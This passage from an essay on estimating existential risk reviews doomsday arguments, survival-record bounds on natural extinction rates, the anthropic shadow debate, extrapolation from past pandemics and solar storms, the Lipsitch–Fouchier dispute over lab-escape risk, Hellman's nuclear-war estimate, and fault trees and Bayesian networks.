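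Gott's minimum also depends on the starting date. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago would raise it to 51,000 years, while counting from the first nuclear weapons in 1945 would reduce it to about two years. Simpson rejects counting from recent landmarks because there will always be one to choose, and nobody can choose the landmarks that are still to come. He thinks having several possible groups is harmless, since each calculation estimates the size of its own group. That is fair, but an evaluator still has to decide whether the event of interest is the end of the species or the end of the genus.

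### What a birth rank can tell us

The formulas also depend on a prior. Suppose that humanity will produce either 200 billion people in total or 200 trillion. If each of us is equally likely to have any place in the order of births, our actual place is 1,000 times as probable in the shorter history. Someone who initially gave the shorter history a 1% chance should then give it about 91%, and a different starting probability would lead to a different answer. Simpson derives his result from a model of how the populations of civilisations vary, but a prior in which the probability of a given total is inversely proportional to its size gives the same result.

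The most common reply, called the self-indication assumption, is that we are also more likely to exist at all if there are more people. In the example, this makes the longer history 1,000 times more probable, which returns the probability of the shorter one to 1%. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography, lists a proof that the two effects cancel exactly.

Simpson answers that a universe can have many observers because it contains a few huge civilisations or because it contains many small ones. In his model, the total number of observers does not depend on how large civilisations tend to be, so larger civilisations have to be fewer. Giving more weight to universes with more observers then does not make a long future for our civilisation more likely. This result depends on that assumption. If the number of inhabited planets is fixed instead, larger civilisations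 do mean more observers, and the cancellation returns. The second assumption seems at least as natural, since the number of habitable planets presumably does not depend on how long their inhabitants survive.

In *Doomsday*, a direct reply to Simpson, Lampton (2020) concludes that the argument "has no predictive power whatsoever". He accepts that we can calculate a typical location in space when we know the complete distribution. But we have records only of humanity's past, so we do not know the distribution in time from which we are supposed to be a sample.

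This may go slightly too far. If everyone who ever lives applied the 97.5% rule to their own birth rank, about 97.5% of them would be right, however many people there turned out to be. But people who know about nuclear weapons, asteroid surveys and falling birth rates know much more than their birth rank, and the rule does not establish how confident they should be once they take that knowledge into account.

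### Doomsday arguments as priors

Beard and colleagues rated these arguments Very Low on everything except accessibility, and the disagreement between Gott and Simpson helps explain why. The calculations take minutes, but they use no evidence about any hazard, and a defensible change of assumption can multiply the estimated risk by more than 200. Beard and colleagues note that authors could quantify some of this uncertainty by repeating the calculation with different assumptions, but rarely do.

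They nonetheless think the arguments can help people choose a prior, which matters more than usual when evidence is so sparse. Suppose one analyst starts with Gott's 0.05% for the century and another with Simpson's 13%. Both then learn something three times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. The first moves to 0.15% and the second to 31%. To reach 13%, the first analyst would have needed evidence about 300 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not.

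Doomsday arguments are less useful for setting a prior than they seem, because an analyst who can use them to justify either 0.05% or 13% has not narrowed the prior down much. Gott's formula already uses humanity's 200,000 years of survival, so anyone who adopts its result as a prior should not then lower it because of that survival, which would count the same evidence twice.

### What 200,000 years can rule out

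The survival record is more useful for setting an upper limit on natural risks. If the annual probability of extinction is p, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is about 10% when p is 1 in 87,000 and about 6 in 10 million when p is 1 in 14,000. Since humanity did survive, an annual probability as high as 1 in 14,000 is very hard to believe.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, did this calculation with a continuous version of the formula. They found the extinction rates at which humanity's survival so far would be one-tenth and one-millionth as likely as at a negligible rate of 1 in 100 million a year. They also repeated the calculation for longer records of survival.

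| Start of the record | Annual rate at one-tenth relative likelihood | Annual rate at one-millionth relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years ago | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco, 315,000 years ago | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals, 588,000 years ago | about 1 in 255,000 | about 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo*, 2 million years ago | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

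An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 is about 0.7% over a century, and 1 in 87,000 is about 0.1%. These are upper limits, not best guesses, so it would be a mistake to quote either as the natural risk of extinction. The 1 in 87,000 limit is based on a relative likelihood of one-tenth, which does not mean there is a 10% chance that the rate is higher. Someone who initially thought the higher rate ten times as probable as a negligible one would end up thinking the two equally probable. The 1 in 14,000 limit is much safer because it is based on a relative likelihood of one in a million, which only an extreme prior could outweigh.

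The calculation works even if the risk varied, because the same limit applies to the average rate over the period. But it requires that the risk today is no higher than that average. This is reasonable for most natural hazards, because modern humans are more numerous and widespread than their ancestors.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their upper limits against other evidence. Estimates of mammal extinction rates go up to 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. These figures are all consistent with a limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, but the highest mammal estimate is above the strictest limit, 1 in 870,000. That limit is also the least secure because it is based on the two-million-year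 record of the genus *Homo*, which survived while several of its species died out. The record is therefore weaker evidence about the risk to any one species.

None of these limits applies to new technologies. Humanity has survived about 80 years with nuclear weapons, which at the one-tenth level rules out only annual extinction rates above about 3%, and hardly anyone would propose a rate that high. The natural limit can still help with natural risks that modern conditions may have changed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the claim that a naturally occurring disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction. For this to be true, modern conditions such as air travel must have raised the risk by a factor of at least 14, or 870 under the strictest limit.

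They also conclude, on much weaker evidence, that risks from human activity are probably greater than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit on natural risk. But the 0.1% is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year. If one year in 75 is that dangerous and the rest are safe, the average is 1 in 225,000, well below that limit but still above the strictest one. The conclusion may well be right, but the survival record establishes only the limit on natural risk.

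### The anthropic shadow

One worry about using survival as evidence is that nobody could have observed anything else. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that this leads people to underestimate how often the most destructive natural events occur.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets with people left to study the geological record, only 50, or 1 in 11, would have had an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero, so they say that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe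 us out.

They think the bias affects estimates of a hazard when it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and people estimate that frequency mainly from evidence on Earth. Their main examples are asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The bias matters less for exploding stars, because astronomers can count those in other galaxies. As a possible illustration, they plot the size of known impact craters against their age and find no very large recent ones. This is weak evidence for a shadow, because very large impacts are so rare that we would expect few or none in a short recent period anyway.

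Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this worry undermined their limits on the extinction rate. They supposed that early humans had to pass some stage, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If this usually takes a very long time, any species able to study its past will have a long history, even if the extinction rate is high.

In their simplest model, the stage is a single chance event, equally likely in any year. However improbable they made the stage, the 1 in 14,000 limit rose by a factor of only about 1.2, and the 1 in 87,000 limit by a factor of less than 2. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and so would have only a short history. The result was similar when the stage became more likely over time or consisted of a few separate steps.

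The inference from humanity's long survival to a low extinction rate fails only if science cannot arise early. In the most extreme model considered by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, science takes a fixed time to arise. If that time is close to 200,000 years, the survival record contains almost no information about the extinction rate. They find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million, which does not affect the argument). Anyone willing to believe in that much luck should also accept that science could have developed unusually fast. They add that modern behaviour, including art and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, which suggests that the timing was not fixed.

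### Is the bias real?

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that no correction was needed. He agrees that survivors on a dangerous planet will usually find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But people who examine the geological record are trying to infer an unknown rate from the number of eruptions they find, and their own survival is also evidence about that rate.

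Extending the volcano example shows how this works. Suppose a million dangerous planets each have a 50% chance of an eruption per period, and a million safer planets each have a 1 in 11 chance. As before, 10% of eruptions are survivable. After 11 periods, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Type of planet | At the start | Still inhabited | Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
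| Dangerous | 1,000,000 | about 1,400 | about 540 |
| Safer | 1,000,000 | about 391,000 | about 38,600 |

An observer finds exactly one eruption in their planet's past. This is true of 39% of inhabited dangerous planets but only 10% of inhabited safer ones, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But there are so few inhabited dangerous planets that the observer is still 72 times as likely to be on a safer one. We would get the same answer by ignoring the risk of extinction and treating eruptions like tosses of a biased coin. The chance of surviving a known number of eruptions doesn't depend on the eruption rate, so it cancels out of the comparison.

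Thomas compares the supposed bias to a study of centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet if the researcher selected them for having lived to 100. If the researcher had instead chosen the same people when they were young, their survival would be good evidence. Whether humanity's survival is good evidence depends on which study it resembles.

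To answer it, Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She can estimate the eruption rate from Earth's record in the ordinary way, since her existence did not depend on Earth's history. A human with the same information differs from her only in knowing that he is the human, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change his estimate.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to the 2019 paper. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as background knowledge that humans eventually became observers, then asked what the rest of the survival record adds. But humanity had to survive to reach that stage, so reaching it is already evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes all the evidence, the correction disappears in every model, even the one with a fixed time, and the original limits still hold.

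This seems the better account, but it depends on Thomas's assumption that we should match our beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, when we already know who we are. Thomas expects this assumption to be controversial. Some philosophers would instead start from complete ignorance about which observer they are, and then update on finding out. That approach can bring back a version of the doomsday argument, and with it a reason to treat events that reduce the number of observers differently from coin tosses.

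The dispute makes little difference to the 1 in 14,000 limit unless science needed a nearly fixed time to develop. It matters more for events that almost nobody would survive. *A Pin and a Balloon*, which accepts the anthropic shadow, argues that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue and that unexpectedly small human actions, such as moderate warming of the climate, could set it off. If Thomas is right, our survival gives no reason to think that Earth is so fragile, although climate science might still provide one.

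Beard and colleagues complained that most estimates based on past events ignore the anthropic shadow. On Thomas's account, those estimates do not need correcting for it. They may still need correcting for erosion and other ordinary losses of evidence, which Ćirković and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

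## Estimates from past disasters and near misses

The survival record puts an upper limit on estimates of natural risk, but it provides little evidence about any one hazard and almost none about new technologies. To estimate those risks, analysts often start from less severe past events, such as influenza pandemics, laboratory infections and nuclear crises. The simplest approach is to count the events and assume the rate will continue. Another is to fit a curve to the sizes of past events and extend it to sizes nobody has seen. Analysts can also break an unprecedented disaster into a chain of steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply those chances. Beard and colleagues grouped these methods together as extrapolation and toy models.

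Most of the resulting estimates give the probability of a pandemic, a war or a storm, but not the probability that such an event would be severe enough to be an existential catastrophe.

### Counting events

Troy Day, Jean-Baptiste André and Andrew Park put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 4% a year, because there had been about ten in 250 years. According to Rowe and Beard, Day and his colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal. If the rate is constant, ten events give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7% a year, which is quite precise for this field. But none of the ten came close to ending civilisation, so the count does not show how often a far worse pandemic would occur.

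A short record can also make events look more regular than they are. The risk analyst Gordon Woo gives the example of Parkfield, California, which had six earthquakes between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. Seismologists expected the next in 1988, but it came in 2004. If the earthquakes happened at random at that average rate, nearly one in five gaps would last 38 years or more.

Many hazards have no recorded occurrences, but an empty record does not show that there is no risk. An event with a 0.4% annual chance has a 67% chance of not happening in a given century. A common rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n years, its annual rate could still be as high as 3/n, because a process that averages three events in that time has only a 5% chance of producing none. By this rule, a century without the event is consistent with a rate of up to about 3% a year.

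These calculations all assume that conditions stay the same. In a 2018 critique of estimates for natural pandemics, David Manheim concluded that the relationship between past patterns and present risk is very uncertain. One of his reasons was the anthropic shadow, which may need no correction. His stronger reason, as Beard and colleagues report it, is that global travel, crowded megacities and factory farming may have made a catastrophic pandemic more likely than the record implies. Medicine and public health have presumably made one less likely, and we cannot tell from a count of past pandemics which effect is larger.

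The record may also be open to dispute. Researchers on existential risk often cite Robert Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although many volcanologists consider it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower.

### Extending a curve

When small events are common and large ones rare, an analyst can use the small ones to estimate the chance of a large one. The estimate depends heavily on which probability distribution the analyst assumes. Suppose that one event in ten kills at least 10,000 people. Under an exponential distribution, the chance that an event kills at least 100,000 is 0.1 to the power of 10, or one in 10 billion. Under a power law in which events at least ten times as deadly are a tenth as likely, it is one in 100. One study assumes an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics, while others assume power laws for solar flares and biological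 attacks.

Researchers have estimated the chance of an extreme solar storm by both counting and curve fitting. The benchmark is the Carrington event of 1859, an exceptionally strong magnetic storm. A similar storm today could damage power grids. Pete Riley estimated the chance of another such event by assuming a power law, while Jeffrey Love used the number of extreme storms in the historical record. Love compared the results and concluded, as Beard and colleagues quote him, that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

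Simple arithmetic supports him, since one such storm in about 150 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability anywhere from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 27. Fitting a power law can narrow this range because it also uses data on smaller storms, but only if the largest storms follow the same curve as the smaller ones, and too few of them have been recorded to check this.

The same problem is more serious for biological attacks, where the curve has to extend to billions of deaths. In a 2017 paper on the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used an earlier finding that deaths from terrorism follow a power law. Rowe and Beard list the inputs, and the calculation seems to go as follows. The chance that an attack kills at least x people is x to the power of −0.5. For 5 billion people, this is about 1.4 in 100,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed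 one attack a year, and that 10% of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction. The annual risk is then 1.4 in a million. (Rowe and Beard describe the 0.5 as the ratio in likelihood between one order of magnitude and the next, but the published result follows only if it is the exponent.)

Because the estimate extrapolates so far beyond the data, a small change in the exponent changes it greatly. At 0.4 the estimated risk would be about nine times higher, and at 0.6 about nine times lower. The formula must also fail at some point, since an attack cannot kill more people than there are. Nearly 80% of the probability it gives to attacks with more than 5 billion deaths belongs to attacks with more than 8 billion, which is roughly everyone. One could treat this as the probability that everyone dies, or as a sign that the formula no longer applies. Millett and Snyder-Beattie avoid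 this choice by assuming 10%, but no data on terrorism could support that assumption.

Their estimate for biological warfare, 5 in 10 million a year, has the same structure. It uses an exponent of 0.41 and the 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. With the same 10% chance of extinction, these inputs give about 6 in a million, more than ten times the published figure. The estimate presumably also includes a factor of about one-tenth for the share of such wars in which biological weapons would be the cause. Anyone updating the estimate would need to know that factor, since it matters as much as the assumed 10% chance of extinction.

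### Escapes from laboratories

The best-documented dispute about a chain of probabilities concerns experiments that make avian influenza spread through the air between ferrets, scientists' stand-in for people. In 2014 the United States government paused funding for new experiments likely to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and gave an illustrative estimate of the risk.

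One estimate starts from accident reports from American laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens between 2004 and 2010. Workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, acquired four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

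They then estimated deaths by assuming that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. Their first version gave 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, which does not match these inputs. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2015) corrects the range to between 20 million and 1.6 billion, for an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

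Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), recalculated the risk for his laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. He kept the structure of the estimate but reduced both factors to account for the laboratory's precautions. He concluded that an infection followed by onward transmission would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years.

Per laboratory-year, the two results differ by a factor of about 40 million at both ends of their ranges. The table splits this factor into its parts. The first two rows are implicit in his figures, and he states the rest explicitly.

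| Change to the original calculation | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses (none, treated as fewer than one) | 4 | Accident reports |
| 10 people with access, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 | Size of the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in general population studies |
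| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy in earlier studies |
| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with reference to earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact, compared with about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | Assumption |
| All changes together | about 40 million | |

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed almost every row. Their case on the first row is much stronger than Fouchier's. He excluded bacterial infections from the count but kept bacterial laboratories in the total, along with laboratories at other biosafety levels. He also took zero infections in n laboratory-years to mean a rate below 1/n, when the usual 95% limit is 3/n. If a fifth of the 2,044 laboratory-years came from level 3 work on viruses, a record of no infections would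 be compatible with a rate as high as 0.7% a year, which is above the 0.2% he wanted to reduce. Lipsitch and Inglesby also point out that viral infections had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in several other countries.

The adjustment for the number of staff is more reasonable, because fewer people have fewer accidents. But it counts everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, including people who may hardly ever work there. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred data from an American government institute that recorded hours of level 3 work. It had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time year, which is more than 160 times the rate per person with access in the other data. At that rate, ten full-time staff would have nearly a 10% chance of an infection each year. However, the institute's data cover 1982 to 2003, and Fouchier argues that the later reports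 better reflect modern safety practice. This is a reasonable objection, though practice seems unlikely to have improved by a factor of 160.

Fouchier is surely right that his precautions reduce the risk of infection. His staff handle the virus only through gloves fitted to sealed cabinets, whereas ordinary level 3 laboratories use open-fronted ones. But he acknowledges that nobody knows how much difference this makes. Lipsitch and Inglesby call the factor of 10 arbitrary, though they accept that some allowance for the precautions is appropriate.

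Both sides have a good argument about vaccines and drugs. Fouchier reports that his staff's antibody levels are far above the usual threshold for protection, and that the laboratory tests its viruses for sensitivity to the drug. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that workers in the original accident reports often had vaccines and prompt treatment too, so the 0.2% already includes part of the benefit. They add that some similar experiments use strains that have no licensed vaccine. This second point matters for a policy on the whole field, but less for an estimate about one laboratory that has a vaccine for its strain.

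Most of the gap comes from the two factors of 100. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate from clinical data that vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious. They also object that quarantine works only if someone notices the infection in time, and that neither measure helps if the virus leaves the building by mistake. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shortly before the exchange, staff removed dangerous material from level 3 containment, believing it was harmless.

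This objection is decisive against the multiplication, whatever the exact figures. Fouchier treats the precautions as though they fail independently, but one unnoticed exposure would defeat both the drugs and the quarantine. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed until the worker has passed it on, perfect treatment and quarantine of the other nine would reduce the chance of spread only tenfold. To justify a 10,000-fold reduction from these measures, he would need to show that fewer than one infection in 10,000 escapes them. Past accidents don't support that claim, since investigators could not find a direct cause for most laboratory infections.

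A rough compromise between the two estimates starts with the original 0.2%, applies the full reductions for the smaller staff and better containment, and assumes that vaccines, drugs and quarantine together reduce the chance of onward spread by a factor of ten. This gives a risk of between 1 in 3.4 million and 1 in 280,000 per laboratory-year, about 340 times lower than the original estimate and about 120,000 times higher than the revised one. The result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it suggests that most of the gap between them came from one mistake about independence rather than from deep uncertainty about the accident record.

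Beard and colleagues present the dispute as two estimates of the same risk from the same toy model, which is slightly unfair to both sides. Lipsitch and Inglesby used average accident rates to discuss a policy for many laboratories, and they listed extra containment and vaccination among the reasons their figure might be too high. Fouchier estimated the risk for one unusually careful laboratory. Even if corrected, his estimate would support restarting the research only in laboratories with comparable precautions, which is the condition he set.

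Even a low probability would not settle the question, because the expected number of deaths could still be high. When the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz challenged these figures, Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, objected that Klotz had not justified any particular adjustment for the safety measures. Klotz (2015), in *Combined Public Comments May 2015*, answered that Fouchier had ignored his main point, a calculation of expected deaths that used the laboratory's own low probability. Combining the claimed one-in-a-million annual chance of an infection with the original 5% to 60% chance of spread and the corrected death tolls gives between 1 and 960 expected deaths a year from a laboratory with ten staff.

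### From a pandemic to an existential catastrophe

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also used a chain for this kind of research, separate from their power-law models, and added the step from a pandemic to an existential catastrophe. They started from a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in American research would cause a pandemic, citing a risk analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Rowe and Beard could not find these probabilities stated explicitly in that analysis. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the range to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research took place in the United States. This gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, which put the annual risk between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

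The 1 in 10,000 figure is not based on data, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie called it a conservative guess. Rowe and Beard interpret it as a realistic lower bound that helped support the argument that biosafety work was neglected. A low figure suits that argument because if prevention is worth its cost when only one pandemic in 10,000 is existential, it is also worth it when the true figure is one in 100.

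The same figure is a poor choice for ranking hazards. Comparing it with another researcher's best guess about artificial intelligence would understate the biological risk by an unknown amount. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cited a survey that gives some idea of how large the understatement could be. Its median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, about 250 times the risk over a century at the top of their laboratory range.

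### Hellman's estimate of nuclear war

Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate concerns one route to nuclear war, a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. Rowe and Beard reconstruct it as a product of four numbers:

- the rate of events that could start such a crisis, 3 in 50 years or 0.06 a year;
- the chance that such an event becomes a crisis, 1/3;
- the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, 0.1 to 0.5;
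- the chance that this use leads to full-scale nuclear war, 0.1 to 0.5.

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or about 2% to 39% a century if the rate is constant.

Hellman's three starting events were the Cuban missiles in 1962, a possible naval blockade of Cuba in the 1980s, and the deployment of American missiles in Eastern Europe. Hellman left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, apparently to avoid seeming alarmist. Beard and colleagues call this open cherry-picking.

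The methodological criticism is fair, but leaving out Berlin and Yom Kippur affects Hellman's result less than it seems to. He set the second number, the chance that a starting event becomes a crisis, at 1/3 because one of his three events had become one. Multiplying this by the first number, the yearly rate of starting events, gives one crisis in 50 years however many other events he lists. Adding Berlin and Yom Kippur would raise the rate to 0.1 and lower the chance to 1/5, leaving the product at 0.02. The omission matters only if the extra events count as crises of the same kind. If both do, there were three crises in 50 years, and the estimate triples to between 0.06% and 1.5% a year.

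The other two numbers are mostly judgement. People involved in the Cuban crisis had put the chance of nuclear use at between 0.01 and 0.5. Hellman raised the lower end to 0.1 because they gave these figures before the West knew that Russian battlefield nuclear weapons were in Cuba. This correction seems sensible, and it affects the lower end of his annual estimate more than his choice of events does, since 0.01 would have given 0.002% a year. The range for escalation came from the personal estimates of President Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara.

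Multiplying the ends of ranges generally exaggerates the uncertainty, because the factors are rarely all near their lowest values or all near their highest. If each 0.1 to 0.5 range has a 90% chance of containing the right value, and errors in the two ranges are unrelated, the 90% range for the final result is about 0.03% to 0.3% a year, a tenfold spread compared with Hellman's 25-fold one. This calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale. The exaggeration is smaller if the errors are related, and they probably are, since an analyst who underestimates the risk of first use is likely to underestimate the risk of escalation too.

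Hellman's range is too narrow in another respect, because he treats the rate of one crisis in 50 years as exact. A single event in that time is compatible with anything from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Ignoring this uncertainty narrows the range much more than multiplying the ends widens it, so the range as a whole understates the uncertainty.

In 2011 Hellman gave a risk of 10% a century. Rowe and Beard say that he drew on the lower end of his 2008 estimate, but that end gives only 2% a century. A 10% risk corresponds to about 0.1% a year, which happens to be the logarithmic midpoint of the 2008 range. A reader who took the 10% figure for a lower bound and adjusted it upwards might be adjusting something closer to a central estimate.

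The 2008 paper also supplied an input for a later fault tree by Anthony Barrett and colleagues on accidental war between the United States and Russia. They took one crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate and three in 50 as the maximum. Their estimate therefore does not independently support Hellman's, at least on the frequency of crises.

### Using near misses

Woo argues that analysts should sometimes learn from near misses, because a short record will probably contain too few of the rarest events. He cites examples from shipping, aviation and terrorism. Asteroids suit this method well. If we ignore the pull of Earth's gravity, about 100 asteroids should pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre for every one that hits. Forty such passes in a century would imply a rate of 0.4 hits a century, or 0.4% a year, even if none had struck. With 40 passes, chance would leave the rate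 uncertain by only about a third in either direction.

Rowe and Beard argue that, for hazards that involve people, an analyst who ignores near misses will underestimate the risk, but one who includes them has to decide what counts as a near miss. They ask whether an aircraft that misses a building by one metre is a near miss, and whether one that misses by two metres is too.

The definition of a near miss need not be a serious problem if the analyst also estimates how often a near miss becomes a disaster. A looser definition gives more near misses, each less likely to have ended badly, and the two changes partly cancel, as they do in Hellman's first two numbers. The analyst can calculate that rate from geometry for asteroids but has to guess it for nuclear crises, where error in the guess can easily outweigh the benefit of counting more events.

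Estimates of the probability of nuclear war can therefore vary widely even when they draw on much the same history. Carl Lundgren, who also used near misses, calculated a 61% chance of nuclear war over the first 66 years of the nuclear age. That averages about 1.4% a year, nearly three times the top of Hellman's range, although Hellman covered only one route to war.

A long list of near misses can be partly reassuring. If there had been 20 comparable nuclear crises and none had led to war, the 3/n rule would put an upper limit of about 15% on the chance of war per crisis. Twenty peaceful outcomes in a row would be very unlikely if each crisis had a fifty-fifty chance of ending in war. The list would still imply a substantial risk if crises were frequent.

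## Models of how a catastrophe would happen

Hellman's calculation for nuclear war follows a single chain of events. A catastrophe could also happen in several ways, and its causes could be linked. To allow for this, analysts build a model of the mechanism, which can range from a diagram with a few boxes to a simulation of the whole climate. Such a model can cover events that have never happened, as long as the analyst understands what would cause them.

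### Fault trees

A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes. An "or" gate joins causes that could each produce the failure alone, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together.

Suppose a space agency plans to deflect an asteroid with two spacecraft, either of which could do the job alone. The mission fails if astronomers find the asteroid too late, or if both spacecraft fail. If the chance of late discovery is 1% and each spacecraft has a 10% chance of failing, the calculation is:

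- both spacecraft fail ("and"): 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%;
- late discovery, or failure of both spacecraft ("or"): 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = about 2%.

The agency can also use the tree to decide what to improve. A third spacecraft would reduce the chance of failure to about 1.1%, which is nearly as good as making late discovery impossible.

Rowe and Beard describe several ways a tree can mislead. The analyst may overlook a route to failure, or may require a combination of conditions when only some of them would be enough. Both mistakes make the estimate too low. Every cause also has causes of its own, so the analyst has to stop somewhere, and Rowe and Beard suggest stopping when there are no further causes that a policy could change.

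### Shared causes

The 1% chance of losing both spacecraft assumes that they fail independently. Suppose both use the same type of rocket, which has a 5% chance of a hidden defect that would destroy them both. If there is no defect, each has a separate 5% chance of failing. Each spacecraft still fails about 10% of the time, so its individual record would look the same. But the chance that both fail is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05), or about 5.2%, and the mission's chance of failure is about 6.2% instead of 2%. Adding a third spacecraft on the same type of rocket would hardly help. Fouchier made the same mistake of assuming independence when he multiplied the benefits of precautions that a single unnoticed infection could defeat.

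An analyst who knows about the defect can add it to the tree as a separate cause. This is harder when a shared condition, such as international tension, makes several failures more likely without making any of them certain. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) points out that in a crisis some kinds of false alarm are more common and leaders are more likely to act on them. The invented figures below show how much this can matter.

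| | No crisis | Crisis | Average over all months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months | 98% | 2% | |
| Chance of a serious false alarm in a month | 1% | 10% | 1.18% |
| Chance that a leader launches after such an alarm | 0.1% | 10% | 0.298% |
| Chance of a mistaken launch in a month | 0.001% | 1% | 0.021% |

The true figure is six times higher than the 0.0035% a month obtained by multiplying the two averages, 1.18% and 0.298%, because the alarms and the willingness to launch tend to come at the same time.

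A Bayesian network avoids this by making the crisis a separate variable, with arrows to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities under every combination of the conditions that affect it. The analyst can also reason backwards, from effects to causes. In this example, learning that a serious false alarm has occurred raises the probability that there is a crisis from 2% to 17%, and 95% of mistaken launches happen in a crisis.

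The drawback is that even this small network needs five probabilities, while the simple multiplication needed two. A variable with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. For an existential hazard, most of these would be guesses, which may be one reason Beard and colleagues in 2020 found no network that dealt directly with existential risk.

Beard and colleagues cite a proof by Andrea Bobbio and others that every fault tree has an equivalent Bayesian network. A reasonable compromise is therefore to start with a tree and add dependencies only where they are likely to change the answer. Crises are an obvious place to begin.

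### False alarms of nuclear attack

Beard and colleagues praise Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's work on nuclear war as an example of good practice. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch nuclear weapons in response. The estimate does not cover deliberate first strikes or unauthorised launches.

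The tree follows the American warning system, and Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's works similarly. When one kind of sensor, such as a satellite, indicates a possible missile, officers investigate. If another kind, such as radar, confirms it, they hold a second conference to assess the threat. If they are then highly confident, they brief the president, who has at most about half an hour to decide, and in some cases no time at all. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States had 43 to 255 single-sensor alerts a year and either zero or two confirmed ones. No false alarm is known to have reached the final stage in the United States, but one did in Russia in 1995, after the launch of a Norwegian scientific rocket.

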